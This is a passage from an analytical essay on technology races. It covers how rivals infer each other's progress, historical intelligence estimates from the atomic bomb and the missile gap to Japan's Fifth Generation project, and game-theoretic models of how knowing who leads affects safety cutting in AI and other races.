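Size doesn't guarantee detection either. Heisenberg's disbelief in August 1945 suggests that one of Germany's best-placed scientists knew nothing of a project with more than 100,000 workers. The Soviet Union was much better informed, partly because one of its spies, Klaus Fuchs, was working with Peierls at Los Alamos.

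Outsiders also count mostly effort rather than progress, because a plant looks much the same from outside whether or not the process inside is working. When a state expands its own programme to learn faster, it gives its rival more to see. The rival may then expand its programme in response, which changes the odds the first state was trying to estimate.

### A rival's success is mixed news

Sometimes the most useful evidence about a technology comes from a rival. Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) models a race in which firms don't know how hard the research is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm learns that it is behind, which is always bad. But it may also think, in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?", because the rival's success suggests that the project is easier than it had feared.

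The effect can reverse the result of Fudenberg and colleagues. In the two-stage race for a prize of 100, the follower quit after the leader's breakthrough. A breakthrough was worth only 33.3 to the follower, so it needed at least 0.3 breakthroughs a year to cover its annual cost of 10, but it expected only 0.2.

Suppose instead that neither side knows the rate in the first stage. It is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05 breakthroughs a year, which averages 0.275. If the follower knew that the rate was 0.275, it would quit when the leader broke through. But an early breakthrough is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it moves the odds in favour of that rate from even to 10 to 1. The follower now expects 0.46 breakthroughs a year and stays in the race, even though it has just fallen behind.

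Choi suggests that this could help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because using it would encourage their competitors. Competitors can also react very quickly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that in 2026 the AI company OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Heisenberg gave his fellow internees a correct theory of the atomic bomb eight days after Hiroshima, though he may have understood more beforehand than his first reaction suggested.

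The cold fusion announcement had much the same effect on other laboratories, though most couldn't reproduce the result. A rival's reported success is good evidence only if it is real, and a government may have to decide how to respond before it can check.

### When the better-informed side quits first

A rival's decision to stop is informative too. In 2009 Sony publicly abandoned a promising type of television display, and other firms soon did the same. After a Japanese consortium gave up on fifth-generation computers, American and British firms gave up too.

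Awaya and Krishna show that a firm that watches for such exits can have an advantage over one that knows more. In their model, two firms with the same costs and abilities compete for the same prize. Before the race, each gets a private hint about whether the technology is feasible, and the established firm's hint is more reliable than the startup's. Each firm can see when the other quits, and a firm that quits cannot return.

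For example, suppose both firms start with a belief of 50%. The established firm's hint is right 80% of the time, the startup's is right 60% of the time, and research is worth its cost only if the belief is above 25%. If the established firm gets a discouraging hint, its belief drops to 20% and it quits at once. Staying to find out what the startup thinks would cost more than it was worth, because the startup's hint is not very reliable and a pessimistic startup would take a long time to leave.

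The startup now knows that the better hint was bad. If its own hint was also bad, its belief is 14% and it quits too. If its own hint was good, its belief is 27%, just enough to continue, and it competes alone for a while. With any other combination of hints, the two firms eventually leave at the same time if neither succeeds. The startup therefore wins more often overall and earns more on average.

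Each firm in the model would still do better if its own information were more reliable. The established firm, which is better informed, does worse because it can learn less from its competitor and because its exit reveals what it knows. When Awaya and Krishna change the model so that firms can't see each other exit, the better-informed firm earns more.

A government that publicly cancels a programme after an expensive study may similarly give its rival the study's conclusion for free. But governments can also cancel secret programmes secretly, restart them, or pretend to have stopped, so the result probably applies less to secret weapons programmes than to the open commercial research it was meant to explain.

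### What a rival chooses to show

A competitor can often choose whether to reveal a breakthrough. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) takes the two-stage race of Grossman and Shapiro and makes each firm's progress private. In this model, a firm can prove that it has completed the first stage without giving away technical secrets, but it can't prove that it hasn't completed it.

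News of a breakthrough discourages a rival that is still in the first stage. But if the rival has already completed that stage, or does so later, the news makes it work harder because it knows the race is close. In Kocourek's model, a firm never reveals its breakthrough after its rival has done so, so the firm that reveals its progress also ends up less well informed.

Which effect is stronger depends on how hard the research is. If it is hard, the rival will probably stay behind for a long time, so a firm announces its breakthrough at once. If it is easy, the rival will soon catch up, so the firm keeps quiet. In between, each firm would prefer the other to announce first, and a firm with a breakthrough announces it only some of the time. Kocourek calculates numerically that firms announce at once if the research is so hard that a firm without any rival would expect to earn less than about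 26% of the prize, and never announce if that figure is above about 35%.

If research is hard, a rival's silence is therefore strong evidence that it doesn't have a breakthrough, because it would have announced one. If research is easy, silence means little, and a firm can only go by the time that has passed. The chance that the rival has completed the first stage rises at first but never reaches 100%, because a rival that had completed it long ago would probably have won by now. A firm still in the first stage gradually loses hope and works less.

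Ding cites a 2026 version of Kocourek's paper, written with Kováč, on when an announcement makes a rival give up. Ding also cites Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), who combine this question with Choi's. In their model, an announcement encourages the rival by showing that the technology is feasible, but discourages it by showing that it is further behind. Firms make the announcement when the discouragement is stronger.

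Kocourek's firms can't lie, because every announcement comes with proof. Without proof, a firm that has achieved nothing has much the same reason to announce a breakthrough as one that has achieved it, so a sensible rival should discount the claim. But the rival may be afraid to ignore the claim, which leaves room for bluffs such as the Soviet boasts about missiles in the late 1950s. An announcement can also be false without being a bluff. According to Hussain, the Utah scientists went public after a single unverified experiment because they had heard that a rival team was close.

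### Warnings that reveal a lead

Competitors can also reveal their progress while pursuing another aim. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a programme to help others fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The disclosure was a warning, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build.

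Ding models a weaker kind of warning that proves a danger exists but contains nothing about the laboratory's technical progress. The warning still suggests that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects run into dangers more often. In Ding's numerical example, 22% of all laboratories are advanced, compared with 70% of those that have found a danger. A rival laboratory gains by speeding up its research only if it is at least 60% sure that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced.

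If the law required every laboratory to report the dangers it found, there would be a 70% chance that the sender of a warning was advanced, and the rival would always speed up. When reporting is voluntary, advanced laboratories keep quiet more often, because they lose more when a rival speeds up. For one level of reward, among laboratories that have found a danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others report it. The chance that the sender of a warning is advanced then falls to 60%, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

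A state can't chase every laboratory that reports, because so many advanced laboratories would then stay silent that chasing the rest would no longer be worthwhile. But if it never chased any, advanced laboratories would report as freely as the others, and chasing would become worthwhile again.

Ding then adds a confidential channel through which laboratories can alert the people who fix the danger without the rival noticing. The rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and laboratories of both kinds report more often. Paying laboratories more to report leads more of them to issue warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one. Above a certain payment, the warnings raise the overall risk of an accident.

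All this applies when the rival thinks it can close the lead. If the lead were too large to close, Ding notes, news of progress would discourage the rival instead. There is still little evidence that firms behave this way. Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its own scheme for giving security researchers access to its models, but Ding concedes that we can't tell from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

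A follower can learn something about where it stands from such a warning while spending almost nothing. But it can't take the warning at face value, because the laboratories with the most valuable leads are the most likely to say nothing. A government can classify any danger it finds in a secret programme, so a rival state would probably learn even less.

### When the answer comes early, or not at all

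Some races can be predicted with much less spending. Britain was ahead in thinking about the atomic bomb, and its MAUD Committee helped persuade Washington that the project was worth pursuing. But once the physics was reasonably clear, the main obstacle to a uranium bomb was producing enough enriched uranium, which required heavy industry on a scale Britain could hardly manage in wartime. An observer who compared the British and American economies in 1941 could have guessed that the United States would finish first. In 1943 the two governments formalised their cooperation, and British scientists joined the American project.

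The two countries were allies, so this wasn't a race in the usual sense, but it suggests that industrial capacity is a good guide to the outcome when most of the remaining work is production, and a poor one when the direction of the research is still open. Of the 17 firms that made hard disks in 1976, only IBM's disk-drive division survived until 1995, according to a history that Awaya and Krishna cite, and many of the innovations came from startups. Size may not have been the whole problem, since a study of one generation of drives attributed about 60% of the turnover to established firms having less to gain from replacing their own products.

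In other races, even full-scale work doesn't reveal who is ahead. The public Human Genome Project and Celera both worked at speed for two years and then announced their drafts together. Failure doesn't reveal who is ahead either. If two equally capable states each spend two years trying to build a weapon and make no progress, both should be more doubtful that it can be built, but neither has learned anything about which would build it first.

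The Manhattan Project left a similar gap in its leaders' knowledge. They pursued a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, partly because nobody could be sure which would work. By 1945 they had answered most of the questions about uranium and plutonium in their own laboratories, but they had to rely on intelligence to learn about Germany's progress.

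## How well have governments judged their rivals in past races?

The leaders of the Manhattan Project believed for most of the war that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to try to build one in time to use in the war. American analysts later misjudged the Soviet Union twice. They expected its first atomic bomb later than it came, and they expected it to have a large force of long-range missiles sooner than it did.

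| Project | What outsiders believed | What was true | When they found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Germany might finish first (1939–44) | A small research effort with no working reactor | November 1944 to April 1945 |
| First Soviet bomb | Most likely mid-1953 (1948–49) | First test on 29 August 1949 | September 1949 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 (1960) | About 4 | September 1961 |
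| Soviet Moon landing | Late 1971 or 1972 (1968) | Four failed rocket launches and no landing | Partly in 1969, fully from 1989 |
| South African bombs | A programme of unknown size | Six bombs by 1990 | March 1993 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | Japan might come to lead in AI (1982) | No commercial breakthrough | About 1992 |

### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and after Germany occupied Norway in 1940, it controlled the main source of heavy water, which some reactors need. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and they continued the research on a modest scale.

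The British were the first to realize that Germany had no large-scale project to build an atomic bomb. By early 1944 their intelligence officers were telling the Americans that they saw no sign of one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. Before the Normandy landings that June, the Americans even prepared Geiger counters in case the Germans had spread radioactive material in the troops' path.

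In November 1944 an American mission called Alsos captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. The following April the mission found the most advanced German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, something the Americans had done in December 1942.

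The American programme continued even though Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. By late 1944 the government had paid for most of the plants, so finishing a bomb would cost much less than the full $2 billion. The United States was also still at war with Japan, which officials had discussed as a target as early as May 1943, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed him.

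Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939. He later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but their source is a magazine article from 1947, two years after Roosevelt died.) So the mistaken fear of a German bomb probably did more to start the American programme than to keep it going.

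### The first Soviet bomb

In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor estimated that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), analysts considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. Steury writes that their projections became "more precise but less accurate". The analysts circulated the 1953 date again on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

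The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Soviet secrecy made that impossible, so they looked for something they could measure and chose uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on rich ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that there wasn't enough Soviet ore for a large programme.

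Better evidence was available. From the end of 1946, a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3–5 tons a year. Calcium this pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and such quantities had no non-nuclear use. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

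In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. But such a project would need more uranium ore than they thought the Soviet Union had, so they kept their ore estimate and discounted the calcium evidence. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

American analysts also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on their own country's project. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman from the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, concedes that analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience. It adds that in the summer of 1947 the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority, which must have made a late date for the bomb seem a safer estimate. But the Soviets knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and they had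 spies in the American project. Burr (2009) estimates that the spying saved them a year or two.

Groves expected an even longer wait, of about 20 years, and Truman doubted that the Soviets would ever succeed (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). In a later book, Houghton blames the failure on organisation. Groves had controlled the whole intelligence effort against Germany, but nobody had the same control over the effort against the Soviet Union. Galen Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, quotes Houghton calling the effort against Germany "immensely successful". That seems generous, since Groves wasn't sure of what the British had told him in early 1944 until the last months of the war in Europe.

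The United States was much better at detecting the Soviet bomb than at predicting it. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the first without a natural cause. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. According to Burr, CIA analysts had repeated the 1953 estimate three days earlier, apparently unaware of what other parts of the government had found.

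Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months". This is true of the earliest possible date, which was ten months off, but the most probable date was off by nearly four years. The surprise helped produce NSC 68, a report that called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr also thinks the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South. The Soviets had kept their test secret to avoid provoking an American build-up, but they didn't know the Americans could detect it.

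### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Americans were right that the Soviets had tested one first, but they misjudged what would happen next.

| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Up to 500 missiles |
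| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers |

By 1961 the Soviet Union had deployed about 4 ICBMs and the United States 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, so the gap favored the United States.

American analysts had good evidence about the Soviet missile itself, because they could monitor nearly all its test flights, but almost none about how many the Soviets were building. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) cites a draft briefing from February 1961 in which the analysts admitted that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave estimates because military planners needed them.

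American analysts made up for missing evidence by reasoning about what the Soviets ought to want. One *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department rests partly on calculations of how many ICBMs the Soviets would need for various military purposes. Analysts judged that mid-1961 would be the best time for the Soviets to threaten American bomber bases, and that they would build enough missiles to do it. The Air Force's estimates of the number of missiles were often higher than the CIA's, while the Army's were often lower.

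British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of the ICBM force, so the missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. (They did rather poorly on medium-range missiles, so they don't seem to have had a generally better method.)

The missing evidence mattered, though, because the analysts had decided that there could be missiles even if they found none. At first this was sensible. Suppose there were ten missile complexes and American cameras had covered 5% of the possible sites. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, so seeing nothing would prove very little. If the cameras had covered half the sites, the chance would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

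The change in coverage came mostly from Corona, a series of spy satellites that began returning pictures in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas most likely to contain ICBM sites. They had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also suggested that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs.

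According to the new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the number was small because Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a smaller model. The Air Force's intelligence chief still disagreed, arguing that the missile's good test record meant the Soviets must have deployed it in substantial numbers. The earlier estimates rested on the same mistaken inference, which overlooks that a state able to build a weapon may prefer to wait for a better one.

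The false alarm had large effects. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. As with Germany, correcting the mistake didn't stop the missile build-up. The United States had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead.

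### Sputnik and the Moon

Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, the CIA had published two estimates with dates for a Soviet satellite. The Soviets had also announced that they planned to launch one, and an aide to President Eisenhower later recalled that the president had been thinking about the possibility for years. Ryan and Keeley use this evidence in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* to show that it is too simple to say, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do, that American policymakers had underestimated Soviet progress and were surprised by the launch.

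The American government misjudged the public reaction to Sputnik more than it misjudged the Soviet programme, about which it had good information. It lost because it wasn't really racing. It hadn't considered the first satellite worth much extra money, and an Army team that could probably have launched one in 1956 didn't have permission to try. After Sputnik, the United States needed only four months to launch its own.

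The race to the Moon was harder to assess, because analysts had to judge what the Soviets intended as well as what they could do. Kennedy committed the United States to a landing in May 1961. Soviet leaders secretly decided on one in 1964 but were vague in public, and some Western commentators doubted that there was a race.

American satellites photographed the enormous launch pads the Soviets were building for a Moon rocket, so the CIA knew a major project was under way. In April 1968 its analysts judged that the Soviets weren't trying to match the American schedule and would probably attempt a landing in late 1971 or 1972. They were right that the Soviets were behind, but partly wrong about why. The Soviets had hoped to land by 1968, but a shortage of money, quarrels between their designers and a late start had delayed them. Their rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and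 1972.

The United States therefore had fairly good reason to think it would win the race to land, and it kept going at full speed. It was less sure of winning the smaller race to send people around the Moon without landing. Intelligence that the Soviets might soon try this was one reason NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968. Until 1989, Moscow denied that it had been racing.

### Secret programmes

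South Africa finished its first atomic bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. They were simple fission bombs, not thermonuclear ones as Emery-Xu and colleagues say. Other governments knew that South Africa was interested in nuclear weapons. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the superpowers and their allies pressed South Africa not to use the site. But other governments didn't know how many bombs South Africa had built until President F. W. de Klerk announced the number in March 1993, after the bombs had been dismantled.

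Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa's secrecy prevented a nuclear race, because rivals didn't know how far behind they were. That may be right, but it isn't clear who would have raced, since none of South Africa's neighbours was in a position to build a bomb.

Soviet biological weapons are a better example of how secrecy can distort governments' views of their rivals. The United States publicly renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which Western governments understood properly only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists put speed ahead of safety partly because they feared the Americans might catch up. If so, they were taking risks to stay ahead of a rival that had already stopped. Because they worked in a secret programme themselves,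 they found the American renunciation hard to believe.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once to reason from logical rules. The Japanese had explained the plan to foreign scientists at a conference in Tokyo in 1981, so other governments could learn about it without spying. Japan had recently overtaken American firms in memory chips, and many people expected it to do the same in artificial intelligence.

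Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million, and the American defence department with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it planned at about $1 billion over ten years. (The American programme had military aims of its own, so Japan wasn't the only cause.)

The Japanese project produced working machines, but by the time it ended, ordinary processors had improved so much that there was little demand for specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Foreign governments had known the project's goal, schedule and rough budget, but neither they nor the Japanese could have known whether the approach would work.

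### Are overestimates or underestimates more common?

These cases are famous mostly because somebody got them wrong, so they can't show how often governments are wrong. Friedman (2013), in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, points out that American intelligence agencies have never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates. They investigate conspicuous failures, which leaves out the estimates that turned out to be right.

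The best substitute is research on nuclear programmes, where enough time has passed to check many estimates. It gives conflicting answers.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American intelligence on 16 countries that analysts thought had pursued nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the United States overestimated nine of them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of this research, describes the record as uneven. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a later version, *Misestimation*, in 2014. Montgomery suspects that policy distorts the estimates. For instance, warnings about North Korea became more ominous as American policy towards it hardened.

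Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared declassified estimates with what is now known and concluded that the Americans and British were right well over 90% of the time. He reports that underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

Both findings could be right. A count of countries includes each programme once, however many estimates analysts wrote about it, while Bollfrass's percentages depend on the number of estimates. Many of those estimates must have been fairly easy, because most countries never came close to a bomb.

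In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) asked a different question, whether American analysts could tell which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Miller collected nearly 200 testable judgments made from 1957 to 1966 and found close to 80% correct. The figures in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* let readers separate false alarms, in which analysts wrongly expected a country to seek weapons, from misses.

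| Period | Judgments | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 135 | 8 | 13 |

The bias changed direction within a few years. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right 25 times out of 43 in 1957–58, more often than the analysts were. In 1960–66, the same person would have been right 100 times out of 156, well short of the analysts' 135.

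Their confident judgments also became more accurate. In the first period, they treated 14 claims of nuclear ambition as certain, and only 6 were true. In the second, 29 of 31 such claims were true. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures, after ruling out several other explanations. Corona satellites, for example, mostly didn't photograph the countries on which the estimates had improved. However, the judgments aren't independent. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each, so a changed view of just a few countries could improve the score substantially.

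On this evidence, neither overestimating nor underestimating rivals is the more common error overall. Overestimates seem more likely when a rival is frightening and analysts can't see much of what it is doing. A former analyst's chapter in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that intelligence officers leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying more defence than necessary. They rarely considered that the Soviets might be reacting to American programmes, in which case the extra defence could increase the threat.

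Analysts seem more likely to underestimate a rival when they think they have found a bottleneck, as they did with Soviet uranium. If the United States had raised all its estimates after the Soviet bomb test of 1949, it would have overestimated Soviet missile numbers even more during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

Governments would do better to be less sure of their judgments about rivals. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, finds that they are "overwhelmingly overconfident". Officials may well be no better calibrated in their real work, because a secret estimate of a rival's weapons is harder to check than the questions in such a study.

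### Does scale reveal who is ahead?

If large projects are easier to see, a state should learn more about its rival as the race grows. The missile gap is the best evidence for this. A force of several hundred ICBMs needed launch sites that a satellite could photograph, and enough photographs nearly settled the argument over whether the Soviets had such a force. The Soviet Moon rocket also needed launch pads that were too big to hide.

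The Soviet bomb is evidence that governments can misjudge a rival's progress even when its project is large and visible. Western intelligence tracked the project's calcium shipments by the railway wagon, but analysts still got the date of the first bomb wrong because they had to infer the project's progress from its size. Their own country's enormous experience of building a bomb didn't prevent the mistake, and to some extent it misled them.

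Bollfrass found that estimates of a nuclear programme tended to be less accurate the larger and more complex the programme was, and that countries with civilian nuclear power were especially hard to judge. Collecting more information didn't make up for the extra complexity. This may be partly because a large programme gives analysts more to get wrong.

Access seems to improve estimates more than scale does. Bollfrass finds that estimates were generally better where international inspectors had stronger powers, because their presence made it harder to hide work even outside the declared civilian sites they checked.

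## Does knowing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

A better estimate of Soviet forces would have kept the United States from wrongly believing in a missile gap, but in models of races for dangerous technologies, learning more about a rival often does not make the race safer. A government can be careful if it learns that its rival is far behind. If it learns that the rival is close behind, it has a reason to hurry, and hurrying can cause an accident that harms both countries.

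### Speed against safety

A state can usually go faster by skipping tests or using a technology before understanding it. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022). Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but the physicists kept worrying until the first test, in July 1945.

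The trade-off continues after a weapon works. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made an invasion less likely to succeed, but it also increased the risk that someone would start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Three states of knowledge

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this trade-off as a simple game between teams building AI. The game fits any technology race, and with two states it works as follows.

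Each state has a capability x, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its performance is x − s, and the state with the better performance always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term η (eta), called *enmity*, is how much worse a rival's safe win is for the state than its own. If η = 0, the state doesn't care who wins safely, and if η = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

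Take μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, and suppose that neither state knows even its own capability. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Both states then choose the same s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, three things matter:

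- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − η)s, so the extra chance is worth ε × ηs/μ.
- Half the time it would have won anyway, and it now wins with an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/2.

The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(2η), which is 0.8. The risk of disaster is therefore 20%.

If each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium level of safety becomes x/(1 + η), where x is the state's capability. A state with a capability of 0.38 chooses 0.2, and one with 0.95 chooses 0.5. A weak state rarely wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. But slightly stronger states then have to choose less safety to stay ahead of it, and so on up the scale. Even the strongest possible state, at 1.44, chooses only 0.76, which is less than every state chose when none knew its capability. The winner's capability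 averages 0.96, and the risk of disaster is 49.5%.

Finally, let both states know both capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The follower accepts defeat as long as the second amount is at least as large, which means as long as s is no more than Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake:

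leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the follower's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's. With η = 0.9:

| Gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0% |

The follower takes almost no precautions, but it loses, so it never causes the disaster itself. It does harm by matching the leader's performance, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

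Public knowledge thus has two opposed effects. It makes a race completely safe when the gap is 0.9 or more, which happens in about 14% of races here, and very dangerous when the gap is small. Averaged over all possible pairs of states, the risk is 49.5%, the same as when each state knows only its own capability. The two effects happen to cancel out at these values of μ and η. At other values they don't:

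| μ | η | Neither knows its own capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When μ is 3, differences in capability usually outweigh what a state could gain by cutting corners. If states know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when both states are weak, which is rare. If they also know each other's, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. With less enmity, a smaller gap is enough to make the leader careful, so public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

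Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. They call this an *information hazard*, meaning harm that comes from true information. Their formulas support this in every case only when the alternative is complete ignorance, in which a state doesn't know even its own strength. A state that already knows its own strength can't return to that condition, so the practical question is whether it should also learn its rival's. The answer depends on the values used in the formulas.

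### When the better side can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs, but let luck affect who wins. They use the logistic formula, in which a higher decisiveness, m, makes a lead count for more. If P is the first state's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

s1 × P + (1 − η) × s2 × (1 − P)

Lowering its safety by a small ε now raises its chance of winning by ε × m × P(1 − P). Each unit of extra chance is worth s1 − (1 − η)s2, and the cost is ε × P, the extra risk in the races it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

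s1 − (1 − η)s2 = 1 / (m × (1 − P))

If the two states know they are level, P is one half, both choose the same safety, and the condition becomes s = 2/(mη), with a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, level states take every precaution (s = 1) as long as m is below about 2.2. They choose s = 0.44 when m = 5 and s = 0.11 when m = 20.

For unequal states, solving both sides' conditions together gives these risks of disaster under public knowledge:

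| Gap | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 20 | Better side always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 50% | 73% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 15% | 14% | 0% |

In a decisive race, the close contests are the dangerous ones. When m = 2 the order reverses. Level states are perfectly safe, and what little risk there is comes from a follower that cuts some corners and then wins by luck. (If the gap grows to 3, the follower almost never wins, and the risk falls to 0.2%.)

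Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a state's ignorance of its own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge of it, however decisive the race. They also prove that in both cases a more decisive race is riskier, unless the risk is zero. But whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on m. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above that.

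States that can see each other respond more strongly to a change in decisiveness, m. Two states that know they are level gain a lot from a small cut in safety when m is high and much less when it is low, so they quickly become more careful as m falls. A weak state that can't see its rival cuts corners because it is probably behind, and a small increase in the role of luck does little to change that decision.

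The figure of 6 applies only to these values of μ and η. Even there, public knowledge isn't always much worse when m is high. At m = 20 it brings a risk of about 55%, while the risk under private knowledge stays below 49.5%. As m grows further the difference disappears, because the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give 49.5% for both. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition under which μ would have to exceed 2.84 for public knowledge to be the more dangerous in that limit. The formulas put the crossing at 1.44, so the printed condition seems to contain an algebraic slip.)

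A government therefore needs to know roughly how decisive a race is before it can tell whether openness would help. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is safer early in a new field and secrecy is safer near the end. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but states probably disagree most about who is close to the end when the answer matters most.

### Enmity, and whose mistakes count

More enmity doesn't make a state more careful in any of these cases. If the better side always wins and the gap is 0.3, the leader takes every precaution when enmity (η) is 0.3, half of them when it is 0.6, and a third when it is 0.9.

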